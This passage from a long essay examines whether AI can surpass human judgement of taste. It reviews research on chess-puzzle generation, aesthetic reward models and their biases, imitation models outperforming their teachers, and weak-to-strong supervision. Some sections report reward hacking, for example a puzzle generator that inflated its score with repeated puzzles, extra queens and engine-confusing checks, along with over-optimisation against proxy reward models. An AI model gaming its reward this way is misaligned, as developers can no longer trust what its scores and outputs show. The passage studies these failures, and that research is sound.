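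Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The second set may have been easier, and the calculations may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The teaching stage with the earlier version of AlphaZero also favoured concepts easy to pass on, so we can't infer how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. The results still give modest support to Deutsch's view that people can come to understand what a machine understands. The grandmasters had a great advantage because they could play out each line and see whether it worked.

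### Chess puzzles and beauty

Google DeepMind came closer to the question of taste with a system that composes chess puzzles. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles from the chess website Lichess, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A position earned a reward of 1 if it had a unique and counter-intuitive solution, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal.

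A solution counted as unique if the best move was much better than the second best. The winning chances, on a scale from −1 to 1, had to differ by at least 0.5. To measure counter-intuitiveness, the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish, on the idea that a shallow search resembles a player's intuition and a deep search is closer to the truth. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), a follow-up, writes the score as

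r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × m/9

where d is the depth at which the engine first finds the solution and m is the value of the captured material. The score has to exceed 0.1. A solution that captures nothing and first appears at depth 20 scores 0.32 and passes. One that captures a queen, worth 9, and appears at depth 5 scores −0.02 and fails.

No person rated the puzzles during this training, but the formula already reflected human taste. Feng and colleagues chose its weights to match 84 positions they had sorted by hand into good and bad examples of what players find appealingly counter-intuitive. Reinforcement learning raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22 to 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent of the Lichess puzzles. The model also scored well without making good puzzles by repeating one successful puzzle, adding extra queens, and letting the defender give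 pointless checks that confused the engine. The researchers added rules to limit this.

Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, on scales from 0 to 3. The booklet puzzles came from the system's output, but experienced players had chosen them from a shortlist.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
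| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| System, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| System, chosen by people for the booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The system's puzzles beat the Lichess puzzles it had learned from, but only a selection made by people beat the puzzles from books. That selection's lead in creativity was well within the spread of the ratings, though its lead in fun was clearer.

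None of the rating scales measured beauty, and the reward did not include it. Feng and colleagues used themes that players associate with beauty, such as sacrifices, to sort the finished puzzles and choose which to put in the booklet. They report that three well-known experts, the chess composer Amatzia Avni and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, praised the booklet's creativity, novelty and aesthetic merit. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) uses the experts' comments to explore what makes the puzzles beautiful. In one puzzle, White gives up both rooks, the second after a quiet queen move, and wins with only the queen and bishop attacking.

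This praise is good evidence that a system can produce puzzles experts find beautiful. It is weaker evidence about the system's own judgement, because people had already removed the puzzles they liked less. Feng and colleagues concluded that a high reward does not guarantee that people will find a puzzle creative, and that human experts have to decide.

### The aim of the game

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo Zero becomes Go champion without human assistance*. This fairly describes its strategy, but people wrote the rules of Go, including what counts as winning, and designed the program to win. AlphaGo Zero got the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, and nothing extra for an elegant game. If people changed the rules so that the player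 with less territory wins, its skill would be useless until somebody retrained it, and it would have no grounds for preferring the old rule.

Human players have aims besides winning, and they can give up a game that bores them or change its rules. Researchers have trained AlphaZero on variants of chess as well as on the standard game. It can learn to win under the rules they supply, but it cannot learn from its results which variant is most worth playing. The evidence from games therefore shows that a system can surpass every human player without human examples, but not that it can move beyond the aims people give it. To repeat AlphaGo Zero's success with melodies, somebody would first have to define what counts as winning, and people disagree about what makes a melody good.

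## Taste learned from human ratings, 2012 to 2026

No rule decides which of two photographs is better, so researchers who wanted a machine to judge beauty have had to rely on people's ratings. As with the scorer in the melody system, they train a system to predict the ratings, and its predictions can then serve as a reward.

### Average scores and pairwise votes

In 2012, Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin released AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), an early large collection of more than 250,000 photographs from the contest website DPChallenge, with the scores people gave them. According to Goree and colleagues, Murray and colleagues observed that the scores for a photograph usually formed a bell curve, and took this to mean that the average was a good estimate of its quality. But scores would also form a bell curve if viewers had different tastes and extreme tastes were rare, so the shape doesn't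 show that the differences between viewers are noise.

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi built a typical predictor in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026). They took a neural network that could already recognise objects in photographs and replaced its last layer, which names the object, with one that outputs a single number. Then they trained the network to predict each photograph's average score.

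A model that predicts average ratings perfectly can serve many people badly. Suppose half of all viewers rate an abstract photograph 9 out of 10 and the other half rate it 3, while everyone rates a photograph of a pleasant beach 6.5. The abstract photograph averages 6, so the model ranks the beach higher, even though half the viewers much prefer the abstract one.

Scores have another weakness, which Goree and colleagues noticed in a pilot study. People have no common reference point for how appealing an 8 is compared with a 6. Many researchers therefore show viewers two pictures and ask which is better. The formula that turns such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

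P(a beats b) = e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b))

This formula is the melody system's σ(R(a) − R(b)) written out in full. Suppose a reward model scores a picture of a harbour 1.2 and a picture of a wet street 0.4. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.4 is about 1.49, the model predicts that a viewer will choose the harbour with probability 3.32/(3.32 + 1.49), or about 0.69.

If the viewer chooses the street, training lowers the harbour's score and raises the street's, each by a small step multiplied by 0.69. With a step of 0.1, the scores become about 1.13 and 0.47, and the predicted probability falls to 0.66. A vote for the harbour would have moved each score the other way by only 0.1 × 0.31. These changes cancel out when 69 viewers in every 100 choose the harbour. The finished scores therefore summarise votes, and we can't tell from them whether the 69 loved the harbour or barely preferred it.

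*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million such votes on pictures from more than 100 image generators. The developers first removed votes from careless voters. During training, they randomly altered the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation so that the model's scores would depend less on such superficial properties.

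### When a higher score means a worse result

A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those that people have compared. Training a generator to get high scores from it also favours outputs that the reward model overrates. The harder a developer searches for high scores, the more of these overrated outputs they find. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people about every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on data it had labelled, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. At first both the smaller and the large model's scores rose, but with further optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the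 large model's score fell.

In the simplest method, the system writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Gao and colleagues found that the gain according to the large model was then close to

gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which the reward model's errors spoil it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain is 0.8 at a distance of 1. It reaches its peak of 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at a distance of 4, and disappears at 5. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall. Because the final judge was itself a model, this curve is only indirect evidence about people.

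Later work on pictures found similar failures. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied systems that fill in missing parts of a picture. HPSv2, a popular reward model, gave high scores to bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colour. One system, BrushNet, already produced vibrant pictures, and training it on those scores made them far too bright and intricate. The researchers thought the pictures had moved away from what people like. The same reward suited another system, FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures started out plain. This fits the curve, since making a picture more vivid can improve a dull one but spoil one that is already vivid.

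*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training an image model on one reward tends to improve closely related measures and worsen others. For example, a reward for including recognisable objects did not improve scores for colour and visual appeal. The usual rewards did little to reduce visible defects until the researchers added a reward aimed at them.

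Developers can delay the decline by combining several reward models, whose errors partly cancel, or by penalising known tricks. But somebody has to notice a trick before developers can penalise it, and it counts as a trick because people dislike the result. The evidence that a reward model is wrong therefore comes from new human votes, whereas in Go the result of a game could show that the human players AlphaGo learned from were wrong.

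### Whose taste the scores record

Goree and colleagues tested how well average ratings predict the choices of people who did not supply them. They showed 165 new participants pairs of photographs from AADB, a set of nearly 10,000 rated pictures, and asked which of the two they enjoyed more. Participants could also answer that both were enjoyable, that neither was, or that the two were too different to compare. Each participant judged 20 pairs that everyone saw and about 80 that nobody else saw.

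The old averages correctly predicted between 29 and 57.5 per cent of each participant's answers. For 12 people they did worse than random guessing. Scores calculated from the new participants' own choices fitted better overall, but the fit varied just as much from person to person, from 50 to 79 per cent. So no single set of scores would have suited everyone, and the old averages' poor results were not just due to bad ratings.

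It was also hard to predict whose answers would differ from the old averages. Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict this. All the factors that Goree and colleagues examined, including the content of the photographs, explained only 2.3 per cent of the inconsistency. People tended to agree with the old averages on pictures of animals and disagree with them on pictures with military content. Adjusting a predictor to each person's answers on the 20 shared pairs left its average accuracy about the same but doubled the spread, so its predictions became more accurate for some people and less accurate for others.

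Part of the mismatch came from the wording. The original raters scored a photograph's "aesthetic", while the new participants chose what they enjoyed, and one said they always picked the photographs of dogs. Most participants were recruited through a university in the American Midwest, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The effect on users can be hard to see. Goree, in *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?*, points out that many phones take a short burst of photographs and keep the frame that scores best on a few simple measures. When he deliberately moved his phone while photographing a Kandinsky print, the phone kept a less blurry frame than the one he wanted.

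Raters can also share tendencies that most of them would not defend. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested several reward models on 16,000 synthetic face pictures, made by varying 40 attributes of 100 originals. Models trained on human preferences had inherited people's bias towards attractive faces. The bias was weaker in ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that two reward models generally gave the highest scores to pictures of White people. When the researchers optimised pictures to raise their scores, the people shown, who were of various races, became White.

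Whether raters are wrong to prefer attractive faces depends on what they were supposed to judge. A driver's good looks shouldn't raise the score for how well a picture fits the request "a tired bus driver". But raters who were asked which picture they would rather look at may have answered correctly, and the error arises when a developer uses their answers to measure how well pictures fit requests.

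Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, studied what happens when a user deliberately asks for an unpleasing picture. They began with 300 ordinary captions and 12 aspects of picture quality, such as lighting, colour and detail. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for faults in two to four of these aspects, using descriptions of bad pictures from a guide for human raters. Image generators then produced pictures from both the original and the rewritten captions.

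In one example, the altered request asked for a noisy, low-quality picture with poor lighting. A reward model called HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that followed the request and 11.56 to a conventionally attractive one that did not. Guo and colleagues selected their examples, but they report that reward models in general penalised unattractive pictures even when they matched the request. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* only 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically score 10 to 15.

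Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction, because the reward models are doing what their developers trained them to do. They trace part of it to how the developers of HPSv3 chose their data. Raters had to reach 80 per cent agreement with professional artists to take part, and a pair of pictures entered the training data only if confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. These rules remove careless votes, but also most of the evidence that people disagree, which is where a taste for harsh or ugly pictures would appear.

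A developer could reasonably make attractive pictures the default and still follow a request for an ugly one. The reward model with 5 million votes partly supports this by scoring separately whether a picture contains what the user asked for and whether it adds anything unwanted. But a generator that receives the sum of these scores still loses points for ugliness, even when the user asked for it.

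### Predicting one person's ratings

Average ratings predict individuals' ratings poorly, so Abe and colleagues tried to learn the taste of one person at a time. Thirty people in their twenties each scored 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then interviewed them by text, asking 35 questions about the subjects and stories they liked, the pictures that had given them goosebumps, and their tastes in general.

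In the prediction system, a network of the kind described earlier learned first from average scores and then from the person's own. A language model used the interview and the photographs with the largest prediction errors to propose new features, described in words. Another language model judged how well each description fitted each photograph, and a final program combined these judgements with the network's prediction.

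Abe and colleagues tested the system on 45 photographs it had not trained on. Five other participants tried to predict the same person's scores. They could study the 255 photographs the person had already scored, and a summary of the interview, for as long as they liked.

| Prediction | People, out of 30, for whom it beat the best of five human predictors |
|---|---|
| Combined system | 22 |
| Network alone | 22 |
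| GPT-5, shown 12 scored examples for each prediction | 16 |
| The person's own scores, given again over two weeks later | 14 |
| Average score of the other 29 participants | 8 |

The system's predictions of a person's scores were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the network alone, so the interviews added little. They helped more with the photographs a person liked best. The human predictors made the largest errors, and their predictions were biased towards their own tastes. Someone who loved a photograph tended to overestimate how much the other person would like it. A machine predictor isn't biased by its own taste in this way, which may be part of its advantage.

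The most surprising result is that the system predicted a person's first scores better than the person's own later scores did. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. A simpler possible explanation is that the system's predictions don't fluctuate as a person's scores do. Suppose a person's scores for a photograph vary around a steady level with a standard deviation of 0.6. Two separate scores will differ by about 0.68 on average, while a prediction that always gave the steady level would miss a single score by only about 0.48. A system can therefore predict a score better than a repeated rating does without having any information about the person that the person lacks. The system in this study also learned from scores given in the same round as the test scores, when the person's mood and use of the scale were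 the same.

This study is the clearest case so far of a machine moving beyond human judgement of beauty in the first sense, predicting human verdicts better than people do. It covers only photographs and thirty young people, 25 of them men. The human predictors were strangers to them, and a close friend might have done better.

### Predicting the average viewer

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) compared general-purpose models with the average viewer in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*. They used 347 photographs that 511 Japanese participants had rated for beauty from 1 to 9, with at least 12 ratings per photograph. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 and early 2025, rated the same photographs without special training.

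The models' combined average was closer to the human average than a typical participant's rating was, even without correcting for a simple error. The models' ratings were too high by a fairly constant 1.3 to 1.4 points, which could be subtracted. The models predicted an individual participant's ratings better than another participant chosen at random did, but worse than the human average did. We would expect both results from models that had learned what many people's tastes have in common but little of what is particular to each person.

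The models' accounts of how the photographs affected them matched people's less well. The participants marked on an outline of the body where they felt something, and they tended to feel the photographs they found beautiful in the upper abdomen. The models had to report sensations too, although they have no bodies. Most of their answers linked beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet, rather than with sensation in the upper abdomen.

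Abe and colleagues suggest that people rarely describe such feelings precisely in writing, so text contains little for a model to learn from. Some developers have also trained models to avoid implying that they have bodies, which may have distorted the answers. Either way, the models came close to people's average verdict without reproducing the bodily reactions that accompany it. The radio programmer who knows the hits but dislikes them also knows other people's taste without sharing their reactions, though she has reactions of her own.

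### Agreement among models

If many models shared a taste that people did not, we might suspect that the models had found a standard of their own. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups to look for preferences that models share. Six audio model versions compared pairs of songs by the same group, and 28 vision model versions compared pairs of videos with the sound removed. Each model judged every pair five times in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever item comes first.

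Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Across the groups, W ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos. These figures are not directly comparable, because W tends to be higher when there are few judges. If m judges rank at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.17 for six judges and 0.04 for 28. The average correlation between two judges, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), allows a fairer comparison. It ranged from about −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and from 0.45 to 0.76 for videos.

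The audio models hardly agreed with one another. One ranked "Hold On Tight" by the group aespa second of 30 songs, and two others ranked it last. The vision models agreed much more, even when they came from different developers. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how one model ranked a song and how another ranked its video (0.06 on average).

The vision models may have agreed because they had all learned to recognise good camerawork, or because they had learned from similar data and shared its errors. Wang and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results don't establish which explanation is right or show that any model predicts human verdicts better than people do. For three of the groups, they compared the vision models' joint ranking with the number of YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were positive, but only the one for aespa, 0.66,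 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. View counts also depend on the song and on publicity, neither of which the vision models could assess.

### Poems, fiction and pictures that people prefer

In several blind tests, people have liked machine-made work at least as much as human work. In a 2024 experiment, Porter and Machery showed people ten poems, half by well-known poets and half by AI. People rated the AI poems higher and judged them to be human-written more often than the poets' own. Porter and Machery proposed that the AI poems were simpler and easier for non-experts to follow, and that readers took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author.

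Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, looked at the preferences of expert and general readers separately. Writers with a postgraduate degree in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and so did three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The readers were 28 people with the same kind of degree and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which.

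In the first round, the models had only instructions and a few examples. In the second, the researchers trained a separate version of ChatGPT for each of 30 of the authors, using that author's complete works. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers judged the AI passage better written. The first-round figures are probabilities converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | AI with instructions and examples | AI trained on the author's works |
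|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | About a quarter | 58% |
| General readers | About 57% | 70% |

General readers already preferred the AI passages that trained writers disliked. After the extra training, which typically cost $81 per author, the trained writers preferred the AI passages too. The training also removed many of the clichés that had made the earlier passages recognisable as AI writing. A program that detects AI writing identified 97 per cent of passages from the first round but only 3 per cent from the second.

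The human competitors were trained writers imitating other authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The study included no passages by those authors themselves, so it can't show that a model writes better than the authors it learned from. It also didn't test anything longer than a page or two, and plot and structure would matter more in longer work.

With two groups of readers, we also have to decide whose votes should count. The trained writers agreed with one another more about the quality of the second-round passages, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. General readers scored 0.12. Hume would have given the trained writers more weight because they were closer to his true judges. They may have agreed because they had finer perception, or only because they had taken similar courses. If we count only their votes, the AI still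 won, but by a smaller margin.

These votes are harder to interpret because people's preferences are linked to their beliefs about who made a work. In a late 2024 test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, readers tried to identify which of 50 pictures people had made. AI had made 26 of them. The median reader got 60 per cent right, and the two pictures that readers most often named as their favourite were both by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 readers who had named a favourite and judged who made it. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent when other readers judged the same pictures.

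After adjusting for differences between readers and between pictures, Chen and colleagues found that readers were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human when it was their favourite. The link was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones, and it was positive for all 50 pictures. Readers with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI pictures 47 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for its admirers. But in every group, from the most hostile to the most favourable, at least a third of readers had as their favourite an AI picture that they believed a person had made.

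These answers don't show which came first. Readers may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoyed it. They named their favourite only after judging all 50 pictures, so some may also have wanted that choice to be consistent with their earlier answers. The poems give slightly better evidence, because 230 people later in Porter and Machery's research rated each poem before judging who wrote it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a person wrote a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale. This fits the idea that people treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human author, although a sense that somebody had meant something by the poem could have raised both answers.

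### What winning votes can establish

A generator can win votes against every human artist. The Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit, so a picture could in principle score far above anything a person has painted. If it beat the best human picture in 90 per cent of comparisons, its score would be higher by log 9, or about 2.2. That would be a real achievement of skill, but the audience's taste would still be the standard, as with the melody system's tunes.

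Suppose a generator ranks first a picture that nine in ten viewers voted against. The ranking might reflect a merit that the viewers missed, or a fault like BrushNet's. Training on votes would correct it as an error in either case. So the better this training works, the more closely the system's ranking matches the viewers', including any errors that most of them share. Some philosophers argue that art would benefit if AI were less closely aligned with human taste, but a developer who wanted that would have to reward something other than votes.

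Votes change over time. Guo and colleagues point out that many people rejected Fauvism and Expressionism before later viewers valued them. A reward model trained on votes from 1905, when the Fauves first exhibited together in Paris, would probably have scored their paintings lower than one trained on the votes of museum visitors today. If a system learned only from the earlier votes and still ranked the Fauves highly, it would have predicted later human judgement better than most people did at the time. Nobody has tested a system this way, although old exhibition reviews and sale records might make a rough test possible.

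Today's systems also influence the votes that future ones will learn from. Guo and colleagues call it "reversed alignment" when people adapt to a model's taste instead of the other way round. If image generators fill the internet with bright, polished pictures, people may come to prefer them, and the next reward model would score such pictures higher. The votes would show this shift in taste, but not whether people had learned to see something in the pictures or had just become used to them.

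## Models that outperform their teachers, 2023 to 2026

A model trained on votes copies the errors that most voters share, but it can still be more accurate than any single voter. Since 2023, researchers have studied several ways a model (the student) can outperform the people or models whose answers it was trained on (its teachers). Their experiments mostly concern chess, factual questions and chatbot replies, so whether the same could happen with values and taste is a separate question.

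### Majority votes

Suppose eleven judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. The total is about 0.92. A student that learned to give the majority's answer would be right 92 per cent of the time, although none of its teachers does better than 70.

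If all eleven judges err on the same 30 per cent of cases, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. In most real groups, the judges share only some of their errors. Suppose they all err together on 20 per cent of cases, and each errs independently on an eighth of the rest. Each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding judges cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

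A majority can also be less accurate than its members. On questions that each judge gets right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of eleven independent judges is right about 25 per cent of the time. The same applies to moral questions that most people of a period get wrong, so a student trained on the majority's answers would be wrong on them more often than a typical teacher.

This arithmetic assumes that there is a right answer. If 70 per cent of listeners prefer melody A to melody B, a panel of eleven chosen at random will vote for A about 92 per cent of the time, so the panel is a good guide to what most listeners prefer. But it is more reliable than a single listener about which melody is better only if the 30 per cent who prefer B are mistaken.

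### Chess models trained on weaker players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for the majority effect in models that only imitate. They define transcendence as a model trained on the output of several experts earning a higher average reward than the best of them. They trained three models on human chess games from Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being shown a board or given the rules.

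A model that imitated its teachers perfectly would not outperform the best of them. If three players score 40, 50 and 60 per cent against the same opponent, a model that plays like each of them a third of the time should score about 50. Zhang and colleagues prove this generally for experts who are all equally likely to have answered any given question.

The difference comes from how the model picks a move from its predicted probabilities, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as its predicted probability implies. At a lower temperature t, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/t and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the model plays the most likely one about 66 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and more than 99 per cent of the time at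 0.1. A very low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players whose games the model learned from.

The models played 100 games against each of three levels of the Stockfish engine, and lost if they failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and most of this came from large gains in a few positions. A weak player may play sensibly for many moves and then blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a blunder is seldom the most common move, which is the one a model at low temperature nearly always picks.

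The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They also found that players in the 1500 data chose less varied moves from the same positions, which fits this explanation. Presumably players at that level share many of their remaining mistakes.

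They add that their results show only that a model can remove errors, and give no evidence that it could find solutions beyond those of human experts. For example, a model that always chose the most common human move would never have played AlphaGo's move 37.

The same limit matters more in music. Dropping unusual moves helps in chess because most of them are bad. An unusual note in a melody might be a mistake, or it might be what makes people remember the tune. A program composing at low temperature would leave out both, so its music would tend to be more conventional, whether or not the convention is good.

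A model could still improve on many human value judgements by removing random error. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform even a single expert if the expert's mistakes are random. For example, a magistrate might give harsher sentences when she is tired. A model trained on her decisions could apply her usual standard more consistently than she does. But if she is always too harsh with young men, the model will be as well.

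### Combining what different teachers know

Averaging is only one advantage of having many teachers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitating model can outperform all of its sources, and links each to a condition on the training data.

| | How the model gets ahead | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | It gives the most common answer | Teachers whose errors differ |
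| Selection | It gives the answer of teachers who know the subject | Teachers who write more about what they know than about what they don't |
| Generalisation | It combines facts known to different teachers | Enough varied examples of how facts combine |

To control what each teacher knew, the researchers kept the structure of a set of real facts but replaced the names with invented ones, so the model could not already have been trained on these facts. The teachers were simulated experts with a mix of true and false beliefs, and they wrote short paragraphs about people and places in this made-up world.

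In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20 per cent. The experts' false answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the true answer was usually still the most common.

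Selection can let a model outperform its teachers even when people who know little about a subject share the same misconceptions. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of cryptography questions, a cryptographer is the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that merely imitates the text scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent. If each writes half the text on each subject, the model scores 60 per cent, like its teachers. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on the other's subject, the model scores 42 per cent.

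For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can outperform both only if the average of

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

over all the test questions is greater than zero. Here r is how well an expert does on a question, and g is the share of the writing on that question that comes from the expert. In the example with 80 per cent, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both subjects. In the experiments, each expert knew either 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, and the model still came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew.

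The people who know most about a question of values may not be the ones who write most about it. Before the American Civil War, several Southern states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read and write. Many of the people who knew slavery best therefore could not write about it, while slaveholders could publish freely. A model trained on the region's writing would have learned about slavery from the wrong people, and changing its sampling temperature would not have corrected this.

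Selection is easier to imagine in taste, because people write mostly about the art they care about. A model might learn how opera lovers judge opera and how metal fans judge metal, and so have a wider range of taste than almost any person. But it is hard to say whether the people who write about opera hear more in it, or are just the ones left after everyone who found it dull stopped going. In the second case, the model has learned only their preferences.

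Generalisation was the hardest to achieve. One expert might know who taught a composer and another where that teacher was born, but neither alone could say where the composer's teacher was born. After training on 80,000 questions that a single expert could answer by combining two facts, a model correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that no single expert could. Guessing based on which names often appear together would have scored 20 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the teacher's name, it got more than 60 per cent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns generalisation into selection, because each step is a fact that some expert knows.

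This looks like a promising way to move beyond human judgement on moral questions, because many moral conclusions follow from a principle combined with a fact. Suppose some writers argue that it is wrong to cause pain for trivial reasons, and others report evidence that lobsters feel pain. By combining the two, a model could conclude that people should not boil lobsters alive, even if nobody in its training data had said so. If the principle and the evidence are both sound, the model would be right about something its teachers had missed.

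A cook who reads the model's argument can accept the conclusion, doubt the evidence, or decide that the principle was too broad. People sometimes revise a principle when they see what follows from it. Moral principles conflict, and somebody has to decide which takes priority, whereas the invented facts had one correct combination.

Combination is even less reliable in matters of taste. A listener who loves bagpipes and string quartets may hate them together. A program that composes music can try thousands of such mixtures, but it needs a listener, or a model of a listener's taste, to find out which ones work.

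Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of skills that none of the teachers have. AlphaGo Zero discovered new strategies of this sort through self-play. A new moral concept or musical style would probably also be a discovery of this kind.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In all of these cases, the student does better by making good use of many teachers. A student may also outperform a single weak teacher because it learned a great deal before the lessons began. OpenAI researchers studied this in 2023 because they expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model play the part of the human supervisor:

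1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. It became a teacher that still made many mistakes.
2. The teacher answered new questions, and they trained a much larger model on its answers.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They called its score the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

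PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often over 50% for the largest students, and nearly 80% with a change to the training |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% with teachers slightly weaker than the student |
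| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the large student model had already learned from text. If it can already tell a positive film review from a negative one, the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. The change that raised the PGR to nearly 80 per cent rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones.

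With unlimited training data, a student trained only to match its teacher would copy all the teacher's errors, and the PGR would fall to 0. In practice, many students improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains both effects theoretically. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, and it identifies the teacher's quality and overtraining on the teacher's answers as the main limits.

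The poor result on human preferences is the most relevant here, and Burns and colleagues list the reason for it as an open question. They raised the PGR on this task by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student on the text of the replies without any ratings, perhaps because this made the qualities people compare easier for it to pick out. But even a PGR of 1 would not have taken the student beyond human judgement, because the correct answers were people's own preferences and the ceiling was a model trained directly on them. The weak teacher was a small model, and testing whether a student can outperform people would require people in that role and another source of correct preferences.

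The set-up may also be too easy. The large model had been trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the knowledge it needed may have been easy to elicit. It had not been specially trained to imitate small models. Future models will be very good at predicting people, and simulating a human judge may be easier for them than reporting their own knowledge.

### Preferences in 2026

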